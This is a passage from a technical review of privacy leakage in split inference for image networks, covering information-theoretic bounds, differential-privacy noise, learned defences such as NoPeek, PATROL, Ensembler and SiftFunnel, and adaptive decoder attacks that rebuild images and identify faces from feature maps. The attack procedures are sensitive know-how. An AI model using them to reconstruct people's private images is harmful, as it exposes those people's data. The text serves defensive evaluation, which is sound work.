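Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, use the conditional entropy H(x|z), the uncertainty about the image that remains after seeing the feature map. They prove that every attacker's mean squared error per pixel is at least

exp(2H(x|z)/d) / (2πe).

In the one-pixel example this gives 0.0086 again. To estimate the entropy, Xia and colleagues assume the device adds Gaussian noise, and they fit a Gaussian mixture to the features. They treat the entropy of the images as an unknown constant, because it doesn't change during training. Their method can therefore rank two encoders on the same images, but it doesn't by itself give an error in grey levels.

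In October, Bourne and Allison (2026) published a way to fill that gap in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*. They estimate the entropy of the images from a sample, with a stated confidence, by rotating each image's numbers and splitting them into small blocks. They then combine this estimate with a limit on how many bits the release can carry about a record. This gives the ratio of the smallest error any attacker could achieve to the error of the best guess made without the release. A ratio of 1 would mean the release was useless to the attacker, and in the one-pixel example it is 0.0928/0.1 = 0.93.

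Bourne and Allison's results concern training records under DP-SGD. At ε = 8, the ratio was between 0.68 and 0.75 on all four image datasets. On celebrity faces at ε = 16, which most practitioners would call weak protection, it was still at least 0.51 for pixels and 0.59 for LPIPS. They believe theirs is the first limit of this kind on a perceptual score. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a similar argument to limit squared error, also for training records. Bourne and Allison's argument depends on the training method only through the number of bits released, so it should extend to a noisy feature map if someone can limit the bits the map carries. They haven't done this. Their limit holds on average, so individual records can fall below it.

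*Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) addresses feature maps directly but keeps both weaknesses of the original Fisher bound, because its score, FSInfo, assumes Gaussian noise and unbiased attackers. FSInfo needs the second assumption because the paper defines leakage as the attacker's certainty, and an attacker who always submits the same picture is perfectly certain while learning nothing. FSInfo had a correlation of 0.99 with the error of a trained decoder on two networks, but at only four split points each, where almost any quantity that changes steadily with depth would also correlate well. It's a reasonable way to rank the layers of one network, but not a guarantee.

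### Counting components and the Jacobian's rank

In 2024, Huang and colleagues proposed a measure that needs neither noise nor an attack. It has two parts, which they calculate for each layer during training.

The "degrees of freedom" of a layer count the main directions in which its output varies:

1. Run a batch of images through the layer and subtract the average output.
2. Project the outputs at random onto a tenth as many dimensions, to save computation.
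3. Find the principal components, the directions along which the outputs vary most.
4. Count how many of them it takes to cover 95% of the variation.

To estimate the Jacobian's rank, they take random combinations of the layer's outputs, calculate how each combination changes with the pixels, and again count the directions that cover 95% of the total. A high rank means that many independent changes to the image alter the layer's output.

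The measure was tested on a one-layer network for handwritten digits, on LeNet (a small early network) with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AlexNet with CIFAR-100. In every network, both counts fell early in training and then rose. The table shows how far each count had risen from its lowest point by the end of training, next to the accuracy of a membership inference attack on the layer.

| Network and layer | Rise in degrees of freedom | Rise in rank | Attack accuracy |
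|---|---|---|---|
| Digits network, only convolution | 27% | 0.8% | 78.3% |
| AlexNet, convolution 1 | 267% | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| AlexNet, convolution 2 | 525% | 22% | 68.1% |
| AlexNet, convolution 3 | 625% | 91% | 69.4% |
| AlexNet, convolution 4 | 2,900% | 350% | 71.1% |
| AlexNet, convolution 5 | 2,800% | 1,511% | 72.9% |

Within AlexNet, layers with larger rises were generally easier to attack. But attack accuracy rose with depth in every network that had several layers, so layer number alone ranked the layers perfectly by attack accuracy. The measure doesn't work for comparing networks, since the digits network had almost the smallest rises but the most successful attack. The huge percentages also come from tiny starting counts. The published figures imply that the count at AlexNet's fifth convolution fell to one component and then rose to 29.

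Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about whether higher or lower degrees of freedom indicate more privacy risk. Early in the paper, they write that layers with lower degrees of freedom may retain more specific details of the input and so carry more risk. But when they explain the method, they write that high degrees of freedom suggest the layer captures more specific details, and their conclusions link higher values to greater leakage. The second reading makes more sense for rebuilding an image, because a map that varies in more directions can distinguish more images. Someone using the first reading would rank the layers in reverse order of risk.

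The calculation has further problems. A batch of 128 images, the size they used for CIFAR-100 with LeNet, can vary in at most 127 directions after subtracting the average, so the count stays far below the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image. They also sum the gradients over the batch before measuring the rank, so opposite effects in two images cancel. The 95% rule leaves out weak responses. If two pixels have gains of 2 and 0.1, the strong one accounts for 99.75% of the total squared gain and the rank comes out as 1, yet a map without noise determines both pixels exactly. They tested the measure only against membership inference, so it is unknown how well it predicts reconstruction.

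### Estimating mutual information

The mutual information between an image and its feature map covers every attacker and every kind of fact. But it weighs all bits equally, so a yes-or-no diagnosis counts for no more than one bit of wallpaper texture. In a network without noise, its true value may also be the same at a shallow layer as at a deep one.

Calculating the mutual information between an image and its feature map requires the probabilities of both, and no sample is large enough to estimate these directly in thousands of dimensions. Dividing the range of each number into ten intervals gives 1,000 cells to fill for three numbers and 10 to the power of 3,072 for 3,072 numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations. Gao and colleagues approximated the mutual information between one colour channel of the image and the output of each convolutional layer in VGG16 and AlexNet, and the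 result sometimes rose with depth. Later layers can't add information about the image, so the rise must come from the approximation.

A popular approximation trains a network T, the critic, to tell an image paired with its own feature map from an image paired with another's. The estimate is

(average of T over true pairs) − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs).

Apart from sampling error, this estimate never exceeds the true value, so a large estimate is evidence of a leak, but a small one doesn't show that the leak is small. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives an example with 256 equally likely inputs and a "protected" version that is an exact copy, so the true leak is 8 bits. If the critic has learned nothing and outputs zero for every pair, the estimate is 0 − log 1 = 0. A defender who reports a near-zero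 estimate may only have a badly trained critic, and has a reason not to improve it.

A privacy claim should rest on an upper limit on what the feature map reveals, and deriving one generally requires known noise, as in the bound of Xia and colleagues. For an unmodified network, a well-run attack with the right controls is more informative than any of these estimates.

### A reporting checklist

Two papers can report an SSIM of 0.2 for the same network and mean very different things by it. A report on a feature map's leakage should therefore state:

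1. **The split point and everything the device sends.** Name the layer, list any arrays from skip connections, and give the size of any noise. If the report quotes a Fisher or entropy bound, say whether the device really adds the noise that the bound assumes.
2. **The attacker's knowledge and data.** Say whether the attacker has the weights, can send queries, or has neither. Give the number of image–feature pairs, where the images came from, and which generative model or other prior the attack used. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues compare attacks along much the same lines.
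3. **The score without the feature map.** Report the two controls, no map and another person's map, next to the main result. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) defines leakage in this way, as the attacker's chance of success after seeing the release relative to their chance before. An attacker who picks the right face out of 1,000 half the time has gained a factor of 500, while one who guesses the right sex half the time has gained nothing.
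4. **A check that the attack works.** Run it on an unprotected or shallower feature map, where it should succeed, and on shuffled pairs, where it should fail. In one set of experiments that Politis and Pappas re-examined, on language models split between a client and a server, only 4 of the 24 required tests had passed such checks. The other 20 could not support a claim of privacy.
5. **The worst case as well as the mean.** Show the spread of scores over images, the share above a stated threshold, and the worst few images themselves. Give the number of images too. If none of 100 test images leaks, as many as 3% of all images could still do so, at 95% confidence.
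6. **A measure of the harm in question.** If the danger is identification, for example, report Type II matches. PSNR and SSIM can stay for comparison with earlier work.

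## Protecting the feature maps and testing the protection

A designer can add noise to a feature map before it leaves the device, train the network to put less of the image into the map, or keep the map from the untrusted party altogether, for example by encrypting it. Noise and cryptography can give provable protection, but noise strong enough to hide a whole image also hides what the image shows, and computing on encrypted data is slow. Training the network reduces accuracy and speed much less, but it gives no proof of protection, and several published methods leaked more under adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

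### What a formal guarantee costs

Suppose the device runs one convolution of the CIFAR-10 network and sends the resulting 65,536 numbers. The protected record is the submitted image, so the guarantee has to cover any two images. The device first clips the map, as DP-SGD clips a gradient: if its length exceeds C, the device scales it down to C. Two clipped maps can point in opposite directions, so they can differ by up to 2C. The classical formula for Gaussian noise, which holds for ε below 1, sets the standard deviation for every number at

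σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the largest possible difference. With Δ = 2C, δ = 0.00001 and ε just under 1, the square root is about 4.85 and σ is about 9.7C. Across 65,536 numbers, the noise has a total length of about 9.7C × 256, or roughly 2,500C. The signal has a length of at most C.

Even a good classifier that just has to tell one particular cat photograph from one particular ship photograph would pick the right one only about 54% of the time. It can ignore most of that noise by measuring along the line between the two photographs' maps, but the noise along that line is still 9.7C, and the maps are at most 2C apart.

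Better noise can't restore the accuracy, because the definition itself limits it. Suppose the service answered "cat" for 90% of cats. At ε = 1, it would have to answer "cat" for at least 33% of ships, since the definition allows the two rates to differ by a factor of at most e. If it were equally accurate on the other classes, the rates for ships would add up to far more than 100%. With ten equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is e^ε/(e^ε + 9), or 23% at ε = 1, which randomised response on the label already achieves. A small δ hardly changes this limit.

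The ceiling rises quickly with ε, to 79% at 3.5 and 99.7% at 8. An exact calculation puts the Gaussian noise needed for ε = 8 at about 1.2C per number, or 300C in total. But a guarantee at ε = 8 is very weak, for submitted images as well as training records. Repetition weakens it further, because if a camera sends 100 noisy maps of the same parked car, the server can average them and cut the noise to a tenth.

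Noise can also provide a weaker guarantee. For example, the Fisher-information bound of Maeng and colleagues limits how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the image on average, without requiring that the server be unable to distinguish a cat from a ship.

### How Arden reports usable accuracy

Arden is a split-inference system that claims differential privacy for the submitted image at a small cost in accuracy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Not Just Privacy*, describe what the phone does:

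1. Set a random share μ of the image's values to zero.
2. Run the first layers of a network that the developers trained on other images.
3. Scale the result so that no number is larger than B in size.
4. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale b to every number, and send the result.

In Arden, the server's layers learn from public images, using clean maps, noisy maps and maps with deliberately unhelpful noise. On CIFAR-10, Arden reached 79.52% accuracy, compared with 87.42% for a network that received the raw images. Arden's accuracy fell to 32.73% when the server's layers had learned only from clean maps.

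Wang and colleagues state ε = 3.5 for the CIFAR-10 system. For handwritten digits, they report 98.16% accuracy at ε = 0.7. If that ε applied to any two images, accuracy could not exceed about 18%, so the guarantee must cover something much smaller than an image.

Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues count two inputs as neighbours if they differ in a single data item, such as one pixel. A guarantee based on this definition can hide the colour of one pixel, but not necessarily a face, which is made of thousands of pixels.

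The proof doesn't establish even this weaker guarantee. With the noise at the last layer on the phone, their formula is

ε = ln((1 − μ) · e^(2B/b) + μ).

The term 2B/b is the correct ε for releasing one number between −B and B with this noise, and μ is the chance that the phone had already zeroed the differing pixel. But the phone releases a whole array, and one pixel affects many of its entries. In the example CIFAR-10 network, a pixel affects 576 numbers after the first convolution (3 × 3 positions in each of 64 channels). Arden's CIFAR-10 settings imply that 2B/b is about 3.6, so if all 576 numbers could change by their full range, the bound on ε for that one pixel would be above 2,000. Real changes would be smaller, but a proof has to cover the worst case or limit how much the numbers can change.

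The formula has another fault when the phone adds the noise at an earlier layer, because it then divides 2B/b by a measure of how steeply the output of the phone's remaining layers changes with their input. If the next layer doubled every number, the formula would halve ε, even though the server could undo the doubling and privacy would be no better.

Arden may still make inversion harder. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to remove the noise, and it could hardly rebuild the pictures at the noise setting used for the digits, though it partly succeeded with weaker noise. This evidence comes from one attacker and a few pictures judged by eye, so a buyer should give it only limited weight and disregard the stated ε.

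### Training the map to hold less

Learned protection adds a penalty to the network's training so that the layers on the device learn to discard information the task doesn't need. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the information that remains.

NoPeek uses distance correlation. For a batch of images, the training program computes how far apart each pair of images is, and how far apart their feature maps are. If similar images tend to have similar maps, the distance correlation is high, and it reaches zero only when the maps are statistically independent of the images. Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, minimise

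α₁ · (distance correlation of images and maps) + α₂ · (classification loss),

where the two weights set the balance between privacy and accuracy. The device can also prepare its maps before it contacts the server, by lowering their distance correlation with the images while preserving their distance correlation with the labels. This reduces leaks in the early rounds of split learning.

In experiments by Vepakomma and colleagues, the distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22, while accuracy fell by much less. On a set of face photographs, the protected network reached an accuracy of 0.82, and a decoder trained on its maps produced something close to an average face. The researchers acknowledge that a better decoder may exist, and the penalty does not guarantee protection against one. A map that scrambled each image differently could have a low distance correlation and still allow exact recovery.

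In adversarial training, the developer alternates between training a decoder to rebuild images from the maps, as an attacker would, and adjusting the device's layers so that the decoder fails but the classification stays accurate. The developer tunes the layers only against this decoder, and a real attacker may later train a stronger one.

#### PATROL

*PATROL* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines this game with a deeper split. Deep layers hide the image better, but a small device can't hold many of them, so *PATROL* prunes the network. It attaches an adjustable multiplier to each channel, penalises large multipliers during training, and deletes the channels whose multipliers shrink to zero. This frees enough memory to run four blocks of a ResNet-18 on the device instead of two.

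The test network matches photographs of the same vehicle from different surveillance cameras, and the private content is the driver and the inside of the car. On the larger of two datasets, VERIWild, matching accuracy fell by 2.0% to 3.1%, while the SSIM of the rebuilt images fell by about 11%. On the smaller one, VERI, SSIM fell by 20.1%, but accuracy also fell by 12.7%.

The gains are modest. With a decoder attack, PSNR fell from 17.18 to 14.85 decibels, raising the typical pixel error from 35 grey levels to 46. Ding and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether the rebuilt pictures still showed a vehicle. Its success rate on VERIWild fell from 27% to zero, but it also fell to zero with every rival defence, so this measure can't rank them.

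Most of PATROL's benefit came from the extra depth. With two unpruned blocks on the device, its other measures lowered PSNR by 1.8%, compared with 11.2% for four pruned blocks. The memory comparison is also generous to PATROL, since the four pruned blocks took 4.8 megabytes and the original two took 2.9.

One of those other measures is a penalty on how strongly the maps respond to changes in the image. If large changes in the image cause only small changes in the map, small errors in reading the map cause large errors in the reconstructed image. This helps only if the attacker reads the map imprecisely. A layer could lower the penalty by dividing all its outputs by 100, but an attacker with the exact numbers could undo this by multiplying them by 100.

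#### Ensembler

*Ensembler* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) leaves the map almost unchanged and tries to keep the attacker from building a good substitute for the device's layers. The server holds ten different versions of its half of the network. The device sends its map, the server returns the results of all ten versions, and the device combines a secret selection of them, four out of ten for CIFAR-10. A query-free attacker has to train its substitute in front of the server's layers, but it doesn't know which of the ten versions to use.

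With only the first convolution on the device, the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 reached an SSIM of 0.29 against Ensembler, compared with 0.49 on an undefended network, and accuracy fell by 2.13 points. On CIFAR-100, the attack reached 0.26 against Ensembler and 0.46 when the device added noise but used a single server network. Because the ten versions of the server network ran in parallel, the time for a batch of 128 images rose only from 3.94 to 4.13 seconds.

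The unprotected score of 0.49 suggests a weak attack. He and colleagues reached 0.91 from a first convolution without any queries, using the training images and the architecture, which the attacker here also has. The attack that learned from all ten server networks had more information but scored only 0.06, against 0.29 for the best attack on a single network. This suggests that it was poorly trained. There are also only 210 ways to choose four networks out of ten, few enough for a well-equipped server to try them all.

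More seriously, the secret selection happens after the server has received the map. Anyone who can send images through the device's layers can train a decoder on the recorded pairs of images and maps without knowing the selection. The device adds noise, but Liu and colleagues describe it as fixed in advance, so a decoder can learn it too.

#### SiftFunnel

SiftFunnel, a method from *How Breakable Is Privacy* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), tries to shrink the feature map's entropy and the number of nonzero values in it, because in a network without randomness the map's entropy equals the mutual information between the image and the map. The training loss combines the classification loss with distance correlation, a penalty on channels that repeat one another, and a small penalty on the total size of the map. The last layer on the device narrows to a few channels, and a module on the server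 widens the map again. This cuts the device's share of the weights from 299,520 to 14,911.

They justify the approach with Fano's inequality, which limits how often an attacker can be right when uncertainty about the image remains. If H(x) is the entropy of the images, H(z) that of the maps and N the number of possible images, the chance of error is at least

(H(x) − H(z) − 1) / log₂ N.

An error here means any failure to recover the image exactly, even if only one pixel is off by one grey level. For a coarser secret, the formula must use the entropy of that secret. Identifying one person among a thousand takes about 10 bits, so even a very small map can reveal who the person is.

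The table compares the defence with others on CIFAR-10, where the device ran two convolutional blocks. The last column gives the decoder's SSIM, and the scores in brackets are for an attacker who also knew about the layers that the defence had added.

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, white-box search | SSIM, trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.28% | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Gaussian noise on the map | 74.85% | 0.914 | 0.930 |
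| Dropping 80% of the values | 21.18% | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| DP-SGD | 61.83% | 0.948 | 0.994 |
| Penalty on estimated mutual information (VIB) | 88.21% | 0.036 | 0.984 |
| Compressing autoencoder | 90.56% | 0.005 | 0.815 (0.930) |
| SiftFunnel | 85.49% | 0.005 | 0.542 (0.765) |

DP-SGD reduced accuracy by 26 points and left the submitted images almost perfectly recoverable, as expected, because it protects only training records. The mutual-information penalty appeared to protect the images very well against the search but gave almost no protection against the decoder.

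SiftFunnel did best, but it leaks more than the table suggests. On a ResNet-18 cut after its first block, the decoder reached an SSIM of 0.079, or 0.300 when the attacker knew the architecture. When the attacker worked from the output of the server's widening module, SSIM rose to 0.821. Liu and colleagues regard this as a very strong assumption because it requires full knowledge of the server's layers, but in split inference the server has that knowledge because it runs them. The widening module takes only the transmitted map as input, so it can't add information about the image. The map therefore already contained enough information for a score of 0.821, which the earlier decoders failed to extract.

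The mutual information estimates in the same experiments are no better at indicating leakage. They were 0.06 and 0.97 for two undefended networks that both leaked images almost perfectly.

### What adaptive attacks recovered

In 2022, Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, tested adversarial training, added noise and random dropout against an attacker who tries to undo the defence before rebuilding the image. The attacker can query the device's layers and has images like the training data:

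1. Train a stand-in for the whole network on those images, without any defence.
2. Send the same images through the defended layers and through the stand-in's first layers, and record both maps.
3. Train a "distiller" network to turn each defended map into the clean one.
4. Train a decoder to rebuild the image from the distiller's output, alternating with step 3.

The adaptive attack improved most on the ordinary decoder at shallow splits. On a ResNet-50 that predicts gender from celebrity faces, split after its second block, the ordinary decoder reached an SSIM of 0.785 without a defence. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.370, but the adaptive attack raised it to 0.618. The adaptive attack also raised the score from 0.289 to 0.500 against noise, and from 0.416 to 0.591 against dropout. The ordinary decoder had also trained on defended maps, so retraining a standard attack wasn't enough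 to show how much they still leaked.

The adaptive attack gained at most 0.048 at the last convolutional block and at most 0.025 after the average-pooling layer. Defences held up better at those depths, but the undefended maps were also harder to invert because they contain so few numbers.

The attacker in these experiments had a lot of data, 81,040 images from the same collection as the target's 101,299. But it didn't need a close copy of the target network. On CIFAR-10, stand-in networks with three different architectures and accuracies between 61% and 72% gave nearly the same results.

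#### Sparse transmission

Some systems save bandwidth by sending only the largest values in a map, with a list of their positions. In August 2026, Hoefler and colleagues tested whether this also makes the maps more private. They attacked the values and the positions separately, on maps where the device had kept only the largest 5% of values.

The researchers calculate that sending those values at 16 bits each, along with their positions, takes about a fifteenth of the bits of the full map. The decoder's SSIM on small natural photographs fell only from 0.559 to 0.435, and it was 0.428 with the positions alone. When the researchers kept the values but put them in random positions, the SSIM was 0.145, about what a decoder got from random positions with no values.

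The positions can also identify people. Hoefler and colleagues trained a decoder on one group of people and used it to rebuild the faces of others from positions alone. A face recognition network matched the rebuilt face to the right person among 211 in 20.8% of cases, compared with 0.47% by chance. These were Type II matches, made against a different photograph of the person.

A decoder trained on only 100 images scored 0.173 on the natural photographs, higher than the white-box search's 0.059. Training on 100,000 images raised the decoder's score to 0.414. A score of 0.173 still indicates a poor reconstruction, barely better than the 0.142 that a decoder got from random positions, so it doesn't show that 100 images are enough for a damaging attack.

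Simple repairs don't work. If the device draws new random positions for each image, the positions leak nothing, but the server's accuracy collapses. If it always uses the same positions, the values at those positions leak instead.

Shuffling fails in a similar way in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. In *Position Matters* (September 2026), Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi found that shuffling the patches' features cut an ordinary decoder's average SSIM from 0.700 to 0.246. However, an attack that first predicts where each patch belongs largely restored the order.

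### Keeping the map from the server

Leakage from a feature map no longer matters if the server never receives the map in readable form. The simplest way to ensure this is to run the whole network on the device and send at most the final output, which output-only protection can then cover.

Running a whole network on the device can take less time and energy than expected. Wang and colleagues timed several networks on a Huawei Honor 8 smartphone, each processing 100 small photographs. Arden's three local layers took 3.27 seconds, including the time spent sending data and waiting for the reply, and used 1.29 joules. MobileNet, a complete classifier designed for phones, took 4.11 seconds and used 2.82 joules without a server. GoogLeNet, a much larger network, took 36 seconds. Before splitting a network, it therefore makes sense to check whether a small one run entirely on the device is accurate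 enough.

#### Computing on hidden data

Cryptography lets the server run the network without seeing the image or any feature map. With homomorphic encryption, the device encrypts the image with its own key, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only the device can decrypt the result. The encryption schemes support addition and multiplication, which are all a convolution needs. ReLU needs a comparison with zero, so designers either replace it with a polynomial or handle it another way.

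In secure multi-party computation, two or more parties each hold a random-looking share of every number. A pixel value of 7 might become the shares 200 and 63, which add up to 263, or 7 modulo 256. Neither share alone reveals anything about the pixel. Each party can apply a convolution to its own shares, because adding the results gives the convolution of the original numbers. To compute ReLU, the parties have to exchange messages, which takes much of the time.

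Cryptographic protection can be much slower than ordinary split inference. Liu and colleagues, who developed Ensembler, compare split inference with STAMP, a 2022 method that speeds up the cryptography with a small piece of trusted hardware. For 128 images on ResNet-18, split inference took 3.94 seconds and STAMP 309.7 seconds, or about 0.03 and 2.4 seconds per image. STAMP took about 79 times as long, but this ratio is rough because its time comes from its own developers' tests on other equipment. Ding and colleagues cite a slowdown of 14,000 times for cryptographic methods in general. Both slowdown figures are old for a fast-moving field, so a designer should time a current protocol on the actual network. A few seconds per image may be acceptable for a medical scan but not for a surveillance camera.

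Cryptography protects the submitted image against any present or future attack on the feature maps, as long as the server lacks the key and the parties holding shares don't pool them. It doesn't protect the training records, because the customer still receives the correct answers and membership inference can work from those.

#### Enclaves

A secure enclave can run a network's layers as ordinary computation while hiding them from the operator. Memory has often been the limit, so designers are tempted to put only some of the layers inside.

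Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers*, protected part of a seven-layer network on a Raspberry Pi whose enclave had 16 megabytes of memory. To protect the training records, they first measured which layers memorise them. They retrained each layer's weights once on the private half of the data and once on all of it. For each version, they calculated the gap between the network's loss on the private half and its loss on the other half, then compared the two gaps. The risk was lowest in the first layer and highest in the last convolutional layer. They then placed the last layers in the enclave, which added less than 2% to the running time and less than 2.5% to memory use.

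This is a sensible use of a small enclave for protecting the training records, but for the image being processed it has the same flaw as output-only protection. The early layers run in ordinary memory, so the operator can read the image itself or the feature map on its way into the enclave, and hiding the later computation doesn't change that. Mo and colleagues note that the exposure of submitted images runs in the opposite direction, from the first layers.

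Putting the first layers in the enclave instead makes the enclave the "device" of split inference. The map that comes out is open to all the attacks on split inference, as is any array that skips past the protected layers. Partial placement works only if the first exposed map is safe to show, which again requires noise or learned protection. Protecting the image without them requires the enclave to receive it encrypted, run every layer and return only the answer. The protection then depends on the hardware being secure.

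### Testing a defence

A defence can look good because the tester used a weak attack, or because it made the network so inaccurate that little information was left to recover. Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much both matter. Each pair of rows below has nearly the same accuracy. The undefended maps gave SSIM scores of 0.942, 0.762 and 0.397 at the three splits.

| Split after | Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, ordinary decoder | SSIM, adaptive attack |
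|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | Adversarial training | 79.8% | 0.457 | 0.678 |
| Block 1 | Dropout of 90% | 79.9% | 0.537 | 0.653 |
| Block 2 | Adversarial training | 81.8% | 0.167 | 0.331 |
| Block 2 | Dropout of 90% | 81.9% | 0.217 | 0.323 |
| Block 3 | Added noise | 85.9% | 0.144 | 0.159 |
| Block 3 | Dropout of 70% | 85.8% | 0.169 | 0.196 |

At the first two splits, adversarial training protected better than dropout against the ordinary decoder but slightly worse against the adaptive attack. A moderate defence at block 3 gave both higher accuracy and better privacy than a strong one at block 1. Given these results, a designer who can use a deeper split should move the split before adding a stronger defence.

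A test of a new defence could go as follows:

1. Train the undefended network and measure its accuracy and leakage at several split points. This gives the baseline that the defence has to beat, since a deeper split may do as well without it.
2. Train the defended network at several strengths and record the accuracy of each version.
3. For every version, train a new decoder on maps from the defended device, with the noise, dropout or pruning exactly as the device will apply it. A decoder trained on clean maps tells you little.
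4. Attack the defence itself. Train a distiller as Yang and colleagues did, run the maps through the server's own layers first, as in the strongest attack on SiftFunnel, and restore the order if the device shuffles anything. Run a white-box search too if the attacker could have the weights, and keep the best result.
5. If the defence is random, give the attacker as many maps of the same image as it could collect in use, and let it combine them.
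6. Vary the attacker's data, for example from 100 images to 100,000, and include images of other people or other classes. Hoefler and colleagues' decoder worked just as well on classes it had never seen. If the score is still rising at the largest size, a better-supplied attacker will probably do better still.
7. Compare defences at equal accuracy, by plotting leakage against accuracy for all the strengths. A single point for each defence lets the tester choose a flattering one.
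8. Repeat the test with classifiers that predict attributes and, if the training records are private, membership. A map that gives only a blurred picture may still reveal who is in it.
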